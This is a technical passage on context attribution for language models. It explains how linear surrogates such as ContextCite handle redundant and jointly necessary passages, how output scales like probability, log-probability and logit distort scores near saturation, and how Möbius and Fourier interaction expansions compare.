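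The surrogate correctly predicts 1 for the full context. It predicts 0.75 when only A is missing, although f is still 1, and 0.5 when B is the only passage, although f is 0. Its weights also make B look three times as important as A, but the answer needs the birthplace as much as it needs the director's name. B gets a higher weight because two passages give the birthplace, which makes it available more often. Without A′, A and B would each get a weight of 0.5. Adding this copy of A raises B's weight to 0.75, although B and its role in the answer have not changed.

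In the opposite pattern, B alone is enough for the answer, and so are A and A′ together. Adding B then raises f unless A and A′ are both present, and adding A raises f only when B is missing and A′ is present. The weights are again 0.75 for B and 0.25 each for A and A′. However, all three leave-one-out scores would be 0, because no single deletion would remove the answer.

### ContextCite's results on HotpotQA

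HotpotQA's questions are supposed to need facts from more than one document, which would seem to make it a hard test for a linear surrogate. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, where its contexts averaged 42 sentences, ContextCite still matched or beat the other methods with 32 masks. It also beat the baselines they tried on the larger model Llama-3-70B. However, a linear surrogate can score well on both of their metrics even when passages are jointly necessary.

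If an answer needs two passages, removing either one causes the full top-k drop. A method can identify one of them, give the other a score of zero, and still achieve the largest possible drop. In the running example, any method that ranks B first achieves it, whatever score it gives the passage with the birthplace.

The LDS depends only on how the surrogate ranks masks. In the running example, the surrogate ranks all three masks that preserve the answer above all five that lose it. Its LDS is 0.86 rather than 1 only because f takes two values and the surrogate takes six. A necessary pair and a redundant pair both get an LDS of 0.82. So a high LDS on HotpotQA shows that the surrogate can predict which deletions do more damage, but it does not show whether the passages' effects are additive.

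In one printed example, the question asks which artist has worked with King Crimson and also released a solo album in 2011. The answer is Steven Wilson, with the album *Grace for Drowning*. On Llama-3-8B, the four highest scores are 1.82, 1.79, 1.71 and 1.46. The first two belong to sentences about the album and the others to sentences from Wilson's biography. These scores are hard to interpret because four similar weights are compatible with three explanations. The model may have needed a sentence from each document to pick out Wilson. The sentences may instead partly replace each other, since both documents name him. Or each sentence may have supported a different phrase of the answer, and their effects added.

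In a more demanding test of the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took the 2 to 16 highest-scoring sentences for each of 1,000 HotpotQA questions, kept only the documents that contained them, and had Llama-3-8B answer again. The average F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, improved. If a question needs two documents, the shortened context has to include both, so this test can expose a method that finds only one. This suggests that linear scores are often good enough to choose which documents to keep, but it is weaker evidence about documents that must be combined if many of the questions need only one.

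### Questions that need only one passage

*HotpotQA* (2018), which introduced the dataset of the same name, reported that most of 100 sampled questions needed at least one fact from each of two paragraphs. For 42 per cent of the sample, the reader had to identify the entity linking the two paragraphs before looking for the answer. These figures describe the intended reasoning, but it may be possible to answer some questions in fewer steps.

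In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) trained BERT to read one paragraph at a time, so it could not combine them. Each question came with the two paragraphs it was written for and eight distractors. The model reached an F1 of 67 out of 100, while the best systems in their comparison scored just under 70. Graduate students who saw only one of the two needed paragraphs, along with the distractors, scored 82 on 200 bridge questions, compared with 87 for another group who saw everything.

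Min and colleagues then examined 100 bridge questions by hand and found that only 27 needed both paragraphs. In 35, the distractors offered no plausible alternative. For example, one question asks for the former name of an animal that a nature reserve protects, and only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal. Another 26 could be answered using only part of the question, 8 were single-step questions, and the remaining 4 had faulty answers. Comparison questions depended on both paragraphs more often. Using a set of sorting rules, Min and colleagues classed 45 per cent of them as multi-hop and another 36 per cent as possibly multi-hop.

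Distractors can make a bridge passage necessary, but random masks delete distractors too, which makes the question easier and the bridge look less important than it was when the model wrote its answer. Suppose passage T contains the answer, B is the bridge, and R contains a rival answer. The model answers correctly if T is present and either B is present or R is missing. In the full context, T and B each have a leave-one-out score of 1. If each passage is instead deleted independently with probability 0.5, the linear weights are 0.75 for T, 0.25 for B and −0.25 for R. With three rivals instead of one, the weights are 0.56 for T, 0.44 for B and −0.06 for each rival.

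Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built the *MuSiQue* dataset to prevent these shortcuts. They linked simple questions so that the answer to one appears in the next. They hid the first answer in the second question and discarded the pair if trained models could still answer the second question. For example, if the context mentioned only one person known for a satirical novel, they would reject a pair whose second question asks which satirical novel made an author famous. Each context has 20 paragraphs, and the distractors come from paragraphs that answer other questions.

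A model restricted to one paragraph scored 65 on HotpotQA and 32 on MuSiQue. When Trivedi and colleagues left out the filter that removes unconnected questions, the model scored 59 on the MuSiQue-style questions, so the filter accounts for much of the difference. This makes MuSiQue a better place to look for AND patterns, though a score of 32 suggests that some of its questions can still be answered from one paragraph. The filter relied on models from around 2020, and current models may be able to use shortcuts that those models missed.

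A drop in f after a passage is deleted does not prove that the model combined that passage with another. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier to distinguish complete MuSiQue contexts from ones with a missing step, based only on surface features such as word overlap with the question. The classifier ranked the complete context higher 92 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A language model could likewise react to a context that has become less relevant, without following the chain of facts. When Han and colleagues kept every passage and instead replaced the bridge name in the later one, the classifier's success rate fell to 57 per cent. Replacing a name is therefore a useful second test of whether a model connects two passages, although the replacement can be detectable without connecting them. On HotpotQA, a language model that scored each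 passage separately detected such edits almost perfectly.

### When the model supplies a fact from memory

A model may know one of the facts from its training. Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, give the question of who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*, which a language model answered correctly with no context at all. In the running example, the model's knowledge changes which passages matter:

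| What the model already knows | Passages it needs | B | A | A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | B and either A or A′ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Who directed the film | A or A′ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Where the director was born | B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both facts | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row gives the correct linear weights for a different model reading the same context. A model with partial knowledge has weights between those in the rows. Suppose that without B, the model gives the answer a probability of 0.5 as long as A or A′ is present. All three weights are then 0.375, although removing B from the full context halves f and removing either A or A′ alone doesn't change it.

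Human labels cannot establish which passages a particular model needs. For this reason, Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2026), in *XHotpotQA*, distinguish an annotated chain of evidence from a necessary one. Their test gives a model only the labelled evidence, then removes the evidence for one step. The result is 1 if the model was right before the removal and wrong after it, and 0 if its correctness did not change. If removing the evidence for either step gives 1, the two steps are jointly necessary for that model. This is a leave-one-out score computed without distractors, so the result could differ on the original prompt, where a distractor might contain a rival answer.

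Such shortcuts through memory appear to be common on HotpotQA. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), three language models each correctly answered at least 35 per cent of the questions whose context an automatic judge had rated insufficient. The paper attributes most of these answers to knowledge from training, and notes that an incomplete context can still fill a gap in what the model knows. On MuSiQue, Han and colleagues found that a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered only 3.5 per cent of their test questions without any passages. But a model has to know every step to answer without passages, and it could know one step of many more questions while still needing a passage for the other.

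Inventing facts is one way to keep a model from answering from memory. Yun and colleagues rewrote MuSiQue's supporting passages around fictional people and places, then added false chains that branch off at different steps. Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro gave exactly the right answer to 59 per cent of questions with the original passages, 51 per cent with fictional facts, and 48 per cent with the false chains as well. (The paper's main comparison gives 44 per cent for the last condition.) The drop from 59 to 51 per cent may show how much memory had helped, but the fictional facts could also have caused errors by contradicting what the model had learned in training, since the questions still mentioned real entities.

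Invented facts do not remove every shortcut either. *NeoQA* (2025) uses fictional news events, yet accuracy on its multi-hop questions with four answer options was still 54 per cent without any evidence, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The researchers found no obvious giveaways and suspected that the way a language model generated the data had made some answers more predictable.

None of these studies measures how often passages in real prompts form an AND pattern. They mostly count correct answers, while context attribution tracks the probability of the answer the model gave, right or wrong. Fitting surrogates with and without interaction terms to the same model is a more direct approach. Kang and colleagues did this and found that the terms improved predictions on HotpotQA contexts with many sentences.

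### Words as passages

Joint necessity is easier to find among words than among sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite at the word level on DROP, a set of questions that require operations such as counting or adding facts in a paragraph. ContextCite matched or beat the other methods, but its LDS was lower than with sentences.

In one example, the question is how many points were scored in the third quarter of an American football game. The text mentions a scoreless first quarter and a scoreless third quarter, so a reader needs both "scoreless" and "third" to answer. The word with the highest weight, 14.1, is in the passage about the third quarter, and the word with the next highest, 7.09, is in the passage about the first.

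Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave two explanations: that an answer depends on many words, and that those words depend on each other. The second could have a large effect. If an answer needs five particular words, even a surrogate fitted to every possible mask would have an LDS of only about 0.31. Using more masks would help to separate the two explanations, because more masks reduce errors in the estimated weights but cannot make a linear surrogate capture interactions between words.

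## When the answer's probability is already near its ceiling

The examples of redundancy and joint necessity mostly used an idealised f that is either 0 or 1. A real model gives probabilities in between. Because a probability can't exceed 1, another supporting passage can barely raise it once the answer is almost certain. This state, called saturation, can make passages with unrelated content look redundant. Whether it does depends on the output scale f uses, which can be the answer's probability, log-probability or logit.

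### Two unrelated passages

Suppose the answer has a logit of −2 when neither of two passages is present, and each passage adds 3 to the logit whether or not the other is present. The table shows this example on three scales.

| Passages kept | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | 0.12 | −2.127 |
| One | 1 | 0.73 | −0.313 |
| Both | 4 | 0.98 | −0.018 |
| Interaction | 0 | −0.36 | −1.52 |
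| Linear weight of each | 3 | 0.43 | 1.05 |

The two passages' effects add on the logit scale, so the linear surrogate is exact there. In probabilities, the first passage adds 0.61 and the second only 0.25, so they seem partly redundant, although neither repeats anything in the other. They seem even more redundant in log-probabilities, where the gains are 1.81 and then 0.30. The interaction is −0.84 times the linear weight in probabilities and −1.44 times in log-probabilities, compared with −2 times for perfect duplicates.

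When the interaction is measured in probabilities, even its sign depends on the starting logit. If the logit starts at −6 instead of −2, the probability is 0.002 with neither passage, 0.05 with either one alone and 0.50 with both, so the interaction is +0.41. The two passages now look jointly necessary, although each still adds 3 to the logit.

The slopes of the curves explain these results. When the logit rises by a small amount, the probability p rises by p(1 − p) times that amount. This factor is small when p is near 0 or 1, so the probability curve flattens at both ends. The log-probability rises by 1 − p times the same amount, and because 1 − p is small only when p is near 1, the log-probability curve flattens only at the top.

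Methods that score inputs by their gradients have long had trouble with flat regions, where small changes to the inputs don't change the output. For example, if a network's output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1, and both inputs equal 1, then both gradients are zero even though the inputs produced the output. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje designed DeepLIFT in 2017 partly to deal with this problem. It compares the output with its value at a reference point, such as where both inputs are 0, and assigns each input a share of the difference.

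The same issue arises when researchers trace a model's output to its training data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) shows that the gradient of the usual training loss, −log p, shrinks in proportion to 1 − p as the model becomes confident. This can hide useful information about confidently predicted tokens. The gradient of the negative logit with respect to the model's raw outputs doesn't vanish as confidence rises.

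### An answer with two statements

Effects don't always add on the logit scale. Suppose an answer makes two statements, each supported by a different passage. Each statement has a probability of 0.9 if its passage is present and 0.1 if it is missing, whether or not the other passage is present. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the two statements' probabilities.

| Passages kept | Probability | Log-probability | Logit |
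|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.60 |
| One | 0.09 | −2.41 | −2.31 |
| Both | 0.81 | −0.21 | 1.45 |
| Interaction | 0.64 | 0 | 1.48 |

On the probability scale, the first passage adds 0.08 and the second adds 0.72, which looks like an AND pattern. In a sense it is one, because the model is unlikely to produce the whole answer unless both passages are present, but no statement in the answer combines them. The interaction disappears on the log-probability scale, where the product of probabilities becomes a sum. On ContextCite's logit scale, the passages still appear jointly necessary.

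The logit and the log-probability differ by −log(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is small. The false interaction on the logit scale is therefore small when the whole answer is improbable even with the full context, which is usually true of long answers. If each statement had a probability of 0.3 with its passage and 0.001 without it, the interaction on the logit scale would be only 0.09.

Averaging over tokens before taking the logit doesn't remove the problem. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studies interactions between words in a prompt using the logit of the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. If each statement in the example were a single token, the means would be 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, and the interaction would be 1.69.

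Scoring one statement at a time, as ContextCite can, works better. In the example, the first statement then depends only on its own passage, which gets a weight of 4.39 on the logit scale. The other passage gets zero, and the interaction is zero on every scale. This reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it, because one sentence can contain facts from different passages.

Another kind of saturation arises because the earlier part of the answer stays in place when passages are removed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of an answer stating that a man was born in 1990 and is 34 years old, where the context gives his year of birth. The first statement should be attributed to that passage, but the second may not be attributed to any passage, since the model can work out his age from the birth year it has just written. A low score for the second statement therefore does not mean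 that the model made it up.

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) measured how much a model relies on its own earlier words. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, to 120 questions from Natural Questions. When each token of an answer was explained separately, the tokens generated before it received 29 per cent of the total credit and the question received 25 per cent. Keeping the earlier tokens fixed and crediting only the prompt also changed how the prompt tokens ranked, and the rank correlation between the two orders was 0.63. Scores for one statement can therefore be correct and still leave out passages that influenced it through an earlier statement.

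### Why ContextCite fits logits

ContextCite fits its linear function to logits because both are unbounded, and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) does the same when scoring single tokens. Having an unbounded range doesn't mean that the effects of passages add up in logits, and they don't for the answer with two statements.

A second reason is that probabilities can hide real effects. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) studies how language models judge moral scenarios, and in 59 per cent of its test items the model gave "acceptable" a probability below 0.1. Adding 1 to a logit raises a probability of 0.5 by 0.23, but it raises a probability of 0.01 by less than 0.02. The paper instead uses the log of the total probability of words such as "acceptable" and "yes", minus the log of the total probability of words such as "unacceptable" and "no".

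Logits exaggerate differences between probabilities close to 1. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 have logits of 6.9 and 11.5. That gap of 4.6 is as large as the gap between the logits of 0.5 and 0.99, yet the model would give the same answer almost every time at either 0.999 or 0.99999.

Attribution scores can be distorted when the answer's probability is already close to 1. Suppose passage K raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.999, and passage C raises it further to 0.99999 but has no effect without K. On the logit scale, the linear weights are 9.2 for K and 2.3 for C, so C's weight is a quarter of K's. In probabilities, the weights are 0.4995 and 0.0005, so C's is about a thousandth of K's. A reader who sees only the logit weights might conclude that C mattered to the answer, although it raised the probability by less than 0.001.

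Least squares makes this worse by squaring the errors, so a difference of several logits near the ceiling can influence the fit as much as a change that would reverse the answer. The same happens near the floor, where probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰ differ by 23 logits, although the model would practically never produce the answer in either case. Log-probabilities have this problem near the floor but not near the ceiling.

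Clipping every probability to between 0.001 and 0.999 would limit the distortion. All logits would then lie between −6.9 and 6.9, and C would get a weight of zero. But clipping reintroduces a ceiling, so two unrelated passages that each raise the answer's probability close to it would look redundant again.

Rounding can also turn a high probability into exactly 1, which makes its logit infinite. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many language models use, the largest value below 1 is about 0.996, so 0.999 rounds to 1. A program that fits logits should therefore compute them at higher precision.

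### The scales that other methods use

In SPEX, Kang and colleagues use a different scale for the questions in HotpotQA and DROP. They record the negative log-perplexity of the original answer, which is its average log-probability per token:

f(m) = (1/T) log p(m)

The answer is the same for every mask, so its number of tokens, T, is constant. Dividing the log-probability by T therefore shrinks all weights and interactions by the same factor and doesn't change R².

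Log probability suits answers that make several statements, because the effects on separate statements add. But it has a ceiling at zero, and passages whose effects add in logits can look redundant near it. Kang and colleagues find that a surrogate with interactions predicts f better than a linear one, but part of that gain may come from modelling the ceiling.

The same caution applies to their example of a model that describes a photograph as a dog playing with a basketball. They split the image into a grid, blurred random cells and recorded the log-probability of the original description. They found negative interactions between different parts of the dog and interpreted them as redundancy. This is plausible, since one part of a dog may be enough to recognise it, but the ceiling would produce some negative interaction even if the parts' effects were additive in logits.

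The positive interaction they found between the dog and the ball is harder to explain away. If the model had simply recognised two objects and named them separately, the effects would have added on the log-probability scale, and the ceiling can only make the interaction of two supporting parts more negative. A positive interaction therefore suggests that the model used the dog and the ball together. (This reasoning doesn't hold when one part supports the answer and the other opposes it, because the ceiling then pushes the interaction upwards.)

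Kang and colleagues use other scales for other tasks in the same paper. For film reviews, they record the model's raw output for the "positive" class. For a true-or-false puzzle, they take the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False", which is close to a logit when the model rarely outputs anything else. Comparing the sizes of interactions across these tasks therefore makes little sense.

The ceiling can also affect scores based on removing one part of the prompt. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a prompt token by dividing the probability of the response given the full prompt by its probability when that token is unknown, then taking the log. Scoring whole passages in a similar way, by deleting them, would give each of the two unrelated passages log(0.98/0.73), or 0.30, although adding either one to an empty context raises the log-probability by 1.81.

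### How much the choice of scale changes the ranking

Many users only want to know which passages matter most. Leave-one-out scores rank the passages in the same order whether they are computed on probabilities, log-probabilities or logits, because the log-probability and the logit rise whenever the probability rises.

A linear surrogate averages over many masks, so its ranking of passages can change with the scale used to measure the answer's probability. Suppose the context contains passages A, B and D. Without D, the answer has a probability of 0.01 if only A is present and 0.0001 if only B is. With D, the probabilities are 0.90 with A and 0.95 with B. A gets the higher weight on the log-probability and logit scales, because its hundredfold advantage without D outweighs B's smaller advantage with D. B gets the higher weight on the probability scale, because its advantage of 0.05 with D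 is larger than A's advantage of 0.0099 without D. The probability scale gives more weight to the masks under which the model has a realistic chance of producing the answer.

Direct comparisons of output scales are rare. Nguyen made one with Integrated Gradients, using the same 120 questions, model and explained token for each scale.

| Scales compared | Rank correlation | Shared among the top five tokens |
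|---|---|---|
| Raw logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Raw logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The raw logit here is the score the model assigns to a token before converting all the scores into probabilities. Unlike the logit in ContextCite, it does not account for other tokens' scores, so it can rise while the token's probability falls. Comparing probability with log-probability is therefore more relevant, and those two scales agreed least.

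These results show that the scale can matter a great deal, but they may not carry over to ContextCite. Integrated Gradients follows a path through artificial inputs, and the probability has almost no gradient at points on that path where the answer is very unlikely. Nguyen also studied single prompt tokens, while context attribution usually scores sentences or documents. A closer test would run the model on one set of random masks, fit a linear surrogate on each scale and compare the rankings. This would need no extra runs, because all three scales are computed from the same probabilities.

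R² on each scale measures the share of variance explained in a different quantity, so comparing these values would not settle which surrogate is best. It would be fairer to convert every prediction back into a probability and compare the errors, but this would still favour surrogates that are accurate where probabilities vary most.

### Patterns that no scale removes

Changing the scale cannot make perfect duplicates additive. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.95 if at least one of two copies is present and 0.05 otherwise. The logits are 2.94 and −2.94, and the interaction is −5.89. On any scale that rises with the probability, the first copy increases the value and the second adds nothing, so the interaction stays negative. The interaction between two jointly necessary passages stays positive because the value increases only when the second passage is added.

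In less extreme cases, where each of two passages raises the probability both alone and when the other is present, the probability can always be put on some increasing scale where their effects add exactly. That scale may be one nobody would choose, but because it exists, calling the passages redundant or jointly necessary requires a reason for preferring one scale to another.

Logits are the right scale for measuring how much evidence each passage provided, and probabilities are the right scale for predicting whether the model would still give the answer after a deletion. Suppose the logit again starts at −2 but each of two unrelated passages adds 8. The answer's probability is 0.12 with neither passage, 0.998 with either one and 0.999999 with both. On the logit scale, both passages provided strong evidence and their effects add. In probabilities, the passages are almost perfectly redundant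 because either one is enough.

A stricter version of the second approach records only whether the model's answer is correct. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* does this with multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. It measures how much the full context improves accuracy, then how much of that gain remains with only the highest-scoring passage and how much disappears without it. For ContextCite on Qwen3-32B, the top passage alone recovered 57 per cent of the gain, but removing it lost only 7 per cent, evidently because other passages could make up for most of the loss. This test ignores changes in confidence that leave the answer the same, but it also misses a passage that nearly changes the answer.

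### When the model already knows the answer

A model's own knowledge can put an answer's probability near its ceiling before the model reads any passage. If the answer has a probability of 0.98 with an empty context, supporting passages can raise the probability or the log-probability by at most about 0.02, so they all score near zero, however clearly they state the answer.

On the logit scale, a passage will probably score low if the answer is already very likely without it, but this isn't guaranteed. A passage that raises the probability from 0.98 to 0.9998 adds 4.6 to the logit, so ContextCite could give it a high score even though the model would have given the same answer without it.

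*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tests the effect of memory by fine-tuning three models on a set of cybersecurity documents. For each of 1,987 questions, the researchers built a context from six passages, three based on those documents and three based on documents left out of the training. After fine-tuning, the scores from ContextCite and from two methods based on leave-one-out shifted lower. Scores from a fourth method, which uses the model's internal states instead of the answer's probability, changed only slightly.

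The rankings also changed after fine-tuning. The study compares the rankings from before and after using rank-biased overlap, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top positions, and finds values between 0.34 and 0.56. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.33 at the study's setting, so some of these rankings agreed hardly better than chance. Memory may not be the only cause, because ContextCite's ranking also varies with its random masks, and several passages in a context may have been about equally useful.

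The researchers also tried to use the scores to identify passages containing information the model had learned in training. The best method was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is unsurprising, since a low score can also mean that a passage is irrelevant or has a duplicate. Running the model once with no context helps to distinguish these explanations. If the answer remains probable, the model can produce it from memory. If its probability falls sharply, even though deleting any one passage had little effect, the passages can probably replace each other.

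### Cause and support

Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept that users may find a low score unintuitive for a passage that states a known fact, but they regard the score as correct because ContextCite is meant to identify what causes an answer. They call this contributive attribution, as opposed to corroborative attribution, which identifies what supports an answer.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* argues that a good method should give a supporting passage a high score even if the model already knew its content. In the paper's example, a user asks about a function in an old version of the Python library pandas. The context includes documentation that correctly says the function is available, but the passage scores low, possibly because the model learned this in training. A system that discards low-scoring passages could throw away the evidence the user needs to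 check the answer.

This is a good argument for showing users supporting passages, but it doesn't mean the causal scores are wrong. If the documentation had no effect on the answer, saying the answer came from it would mislead someone who wants to know how the model behaves. They might expect correcting the documentation to change the answer, when the model could go on repeating what it learned in training. The causal score is more relevant for finding a planted instruction or the source of an error, while support matters more for checking whether an answer is true. One can test for support by asking whether the passage implies the statement, without removing anything.

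The two kinds of attribution can also work together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to select the passages that had most influenced an answer, then asked the same model whether those passages showed the answer to be correct. On 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, this separated right from wrong answers better than giving the model the whole context. But when an answer comes from the model's memory, the highest-scoring passages may have had little influence on it and may be irrelevant to it. A true answer could then fail the check even though another passage in the context confirms it, so it is safer to search the whole context for support in these cases.

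## Writing the model's response as a sum of interactions

For a context of d passages and a fixed output scale, f is a list of 2^d numbers, one for each mask. A linear surrogate approximates this list with d + 1 numbers. Adding terms for combinations of passages improves the fit, and 2^d suitable terms reproduce every value exactly. The two main ways to choose these terms are the Möbius expansion and the Fourier expansion. Both are exact, but they need very different numbers of terms for the same pattern, and errors affect them differently.

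In the formulas below, f(T) is the value of f when the mask keeps only the passages in the set T. The number of passages in T is |T|, and ∅ is the empty set.

### The Möbius expansion

The Möbius expansion has one coefficient a(S) for each set of passages S:

f(T) = Σ_{S ⊆ T} a(S)

A coefficient counts towards the sum only if the mask keeps every passage in S. In terms of mask entries, the coefficient of passages 1 and 2 multiplies the product m₁m₂. The inverse formula recovers the coefficients from the values of f:

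a(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S| − |T|) f(T)

*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) works this out for two inputs. The empty set gets f(00), the single inputs get f(10) − f(00) and f(01) − f(00), and the pair gets f(11) − f(10) − f(01) + f(00), which is the interaction I. For the earlier example with values 0, 2, 2 and 3, the coefficients are 0, 2, 2 and −1. For larger sets, a(S) is likewise the part of the joint effect that the smaller subsets do not account for.

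Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, computed all the coefficients for a small language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, using the review "Her acting never fails to impress". The words "never" and "fails" each had a strongly negative coefficient, but the pair had a strongly positive one. All the coefficients summed to a score of +0.98. Masking "never" removed every term containing that word from the sum, and the score fell to −0.96.

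The Möbius coefficient of a set S uses only masks that remove everything outside S. For two sentences in the 98-sentence Antarctica article, there are four such masks, and each removes at least 96 sentences. The coefficient therefore describes how the two sentences combine in an almost empty context, which may differ from how they combine in the full prompt. Finding the effect of removing a passage from the full prompt requires adding up the coefficients of every set that contains it.

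### The Fourier expansion

In the Fourier expansion, every term contributes to every mask, and the mask only changes its sign:

f(T) = Σ_S F(S) (−1)^|S ∩ T|

The sign is positive if the mask keeps an even number of the passages in S and negative if it keeps an odd number. Another name for this is the parity expansion. The inverse formula is

F(S) = (1/2^d) Σ_T (−1)^|S ∩ T| f(T)

where the sum runs over all 2^d masks. The constant F(∅) is the mean of f. The coefficient of a single passage is −w/2, where w is its weight in the least-squares linear surrogate, so a passage that supports the answer has a negative coefficient.

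If 1 meant "removed" instead of "kept", the coefficients of all odd-sized sets would change sign, but no coefficient would change in magnitude. The two conventions can be confused because, in their paper on SPEX, Kang and colleagues describe a mask's set S as the removed inputs in one place and as the kept inputs in another.

The main advantage of the Fourier expansion is that its terms are orthogonal. If one multiplies two different terms and averages the product over all masks, the result is zero. The variance of f is therefore a simple sum:

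Var(f) = Σ_{S ≠ ∅} F(S)²

Orthogonality also means that the least-squares surrogate over all masks, for a given set of terms, keeps each term's coefficient from the full expansion. Its R² is the sum of its squared coefficients divided by the sum for the full expansion, excluding the constant in both. In the example with values 0, 2, 2 and 3, the constant is 1.75, the coefficient of each single passage is −0.75 and that of the pair is −0.25. A linear surrogate leaves out the pair, so its R² is 1.125/1.1875, or 0.95, as before.

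Möbius terms can be correlated. When a separate fair coin toss decides whether to include each passage, m₁ and m₁m₂ have a correlation of 0.58, so leaving one term out of the fit changes the best coefficient for the other.

### Converting between the two

The sign for a single passage, (−1)^mᵢ, equals 1 − 2mᵢ. Multiplying these factors together for all the passages in a set turns a Fourier term into a sum of Möbius terms. Collecting the terms for each set R gives

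a(R) = (−2)^|R| Σ_{S ⊇ R} F(S)

Going the other way, each mask entry mᵢ equals half of 1 − (−1)^mᵢ, which gives

F(R) = (−1)^|R| Σ_{S ⊇ R} a(S) / 2^|S|

Both sums run over R and every larger set that contains it. In the two-passage example, the first passage's Möbius coefficient is −2 × (−0.75 − 0.25) = 2, and the pair's is 4 × (−0.25) = −1.

A program can therefore fit a surrogate in the Fourier basis and report the result as Möbius coefficients, which are easier to read because each one applies only when certain passages are present.

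### AND and OR patterns in each basis

If an answer needs all of k passages, f is the product of their mask entries, which is a single Möbius term with coefficient 1. If any one of k passages is enough, f is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − mᵢ). Multiplying this out for three copies gives

f = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ − m₁m₂ − m₁m₃ − m₂m₃ + m₁m₂m₃

An OR of k passages has 2^k − 1 Möbius terms, with coefficients of +1 for sets of odd size and −1 for sets of even size. Five duplicates need 31 terms, and ten need 1,023. A method that looks for a few large Möbius coefficients therefore works well for jointly necessary passages but poorly for duplicates.

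The Fourier expansion treats the two patterns almost alike.

| Pattern of k passages | Möbius terms | Fourier terms | Fourier constant | Other Fourier coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All needed (AND) | 1 | 2^k | 2^−k | +2^−k for even-sized sets, −2^−k for odd-sized sets |
| Any one enough (OR) | 2^k − 1 | 2^k | 1 − 2^−k | −2^−k for every set |

Redundant passages and jointly necessary passages have the same single-passage coefficients, so a linear surrogate gives both patterns the same weights. Their pairwise coefficients have the same size but opposite signs, so a surrogate with pairwise terms can distinguish the two patterns.

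Apart from the constant, all 2^k − 1 coefficients have the same size, so each accounts for the same share of the variance. A surrogate that allows terms for up to t passages includes C(k, j) of them at each order j. For t up to k, its best possible R² is therefore

R² = Σ_{j=1..t} C(k, j) / (2^k − 1)

For t = 1, this is the earlier formula k/(2^k − 1). The table gives the results for larger t.

| Duplicates, or passages all needed | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 |
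|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

With five duplicates, a pairwise surrogate explains only 15/31 (0.48) of the variance, even if it is fitted to every possible mask. To explain at least half of the variance, t must be at least k/2. Pairwise terms therefore help a lot with small groups of passages but are nearly useless for an all-or-nothing group of ten.

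### The running example

In the running example, the answer needs B, which names the director, and either A or A′, which both give the birthplace. Using the passages' letters for their mask entries, the Möbius expansion is

f = AB + A′B − AA′B

The first two terms represent the two ways to support the answer, and the third prevents double counting when both are available. The pair AA′ has a coefficient of zero, even though the two passages are duplicates, because neither has any effect without B. Their redundancy appears only in the term with all three passages, so someone who looked only at pairs in the Möbius expansion would miss it.

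The Fourier expansion has eight terms:

| Set | ∅ | B | A | A′ | AB | A′B | AA′ | AA′B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 3/8 | −3/8 | −1/8 | −1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | −1/8 | 1/8 |

Here the pair AA′ does have a negative coefficient, because a Fourier coefficient averages over masks with and without B. The squares of all the coefficients except the constant sum to 15/64. The single passages contribute 11/64, which gives the linear surrogate's R² of 11/15. The pairs add another 3/64, so the best pairwise surrogate has an R² of 14/15, or 0.93. Written with products of mask entries, it is

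f̂ = −0.125 + 0.25(A + A′ + B) + 0.5AB + 0.5A′B − 0.5AA′

The signs make sense because B helps each birthplace passage and the birthplace passages can replace each other. But leaving out the three-way term makes every prediction wrong by exactly 1/8. The surrogate predicts 1.125 for the full context and 0.875 after removing A, a loss of 0.25 when the true loss is zero. The linear surrogate predicted the same loss. A surrogate with an R² of 0.93 can therefore still give a misleading answer about a single deletion.

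### The effect of noise

Suppose each measurement of f contains an independent error with standard deviation σ. The Möbius coefficient of a set S adds and subtracts 2^|S| measurements, so its error has standard deviation 2^(|S|/2) σ. This is 5.7σ for a set of five passages and 32σ for a set of ten.

A Fourier coefficient is an average over masks, so errors tend to cancel. If we estimate it from n random masks, noise with standard deviation σ causes an error of about σ/√n, or σ/32 with 1,024 masks. The terms we don't estimate add a sampling error that shrinks at the same rate.

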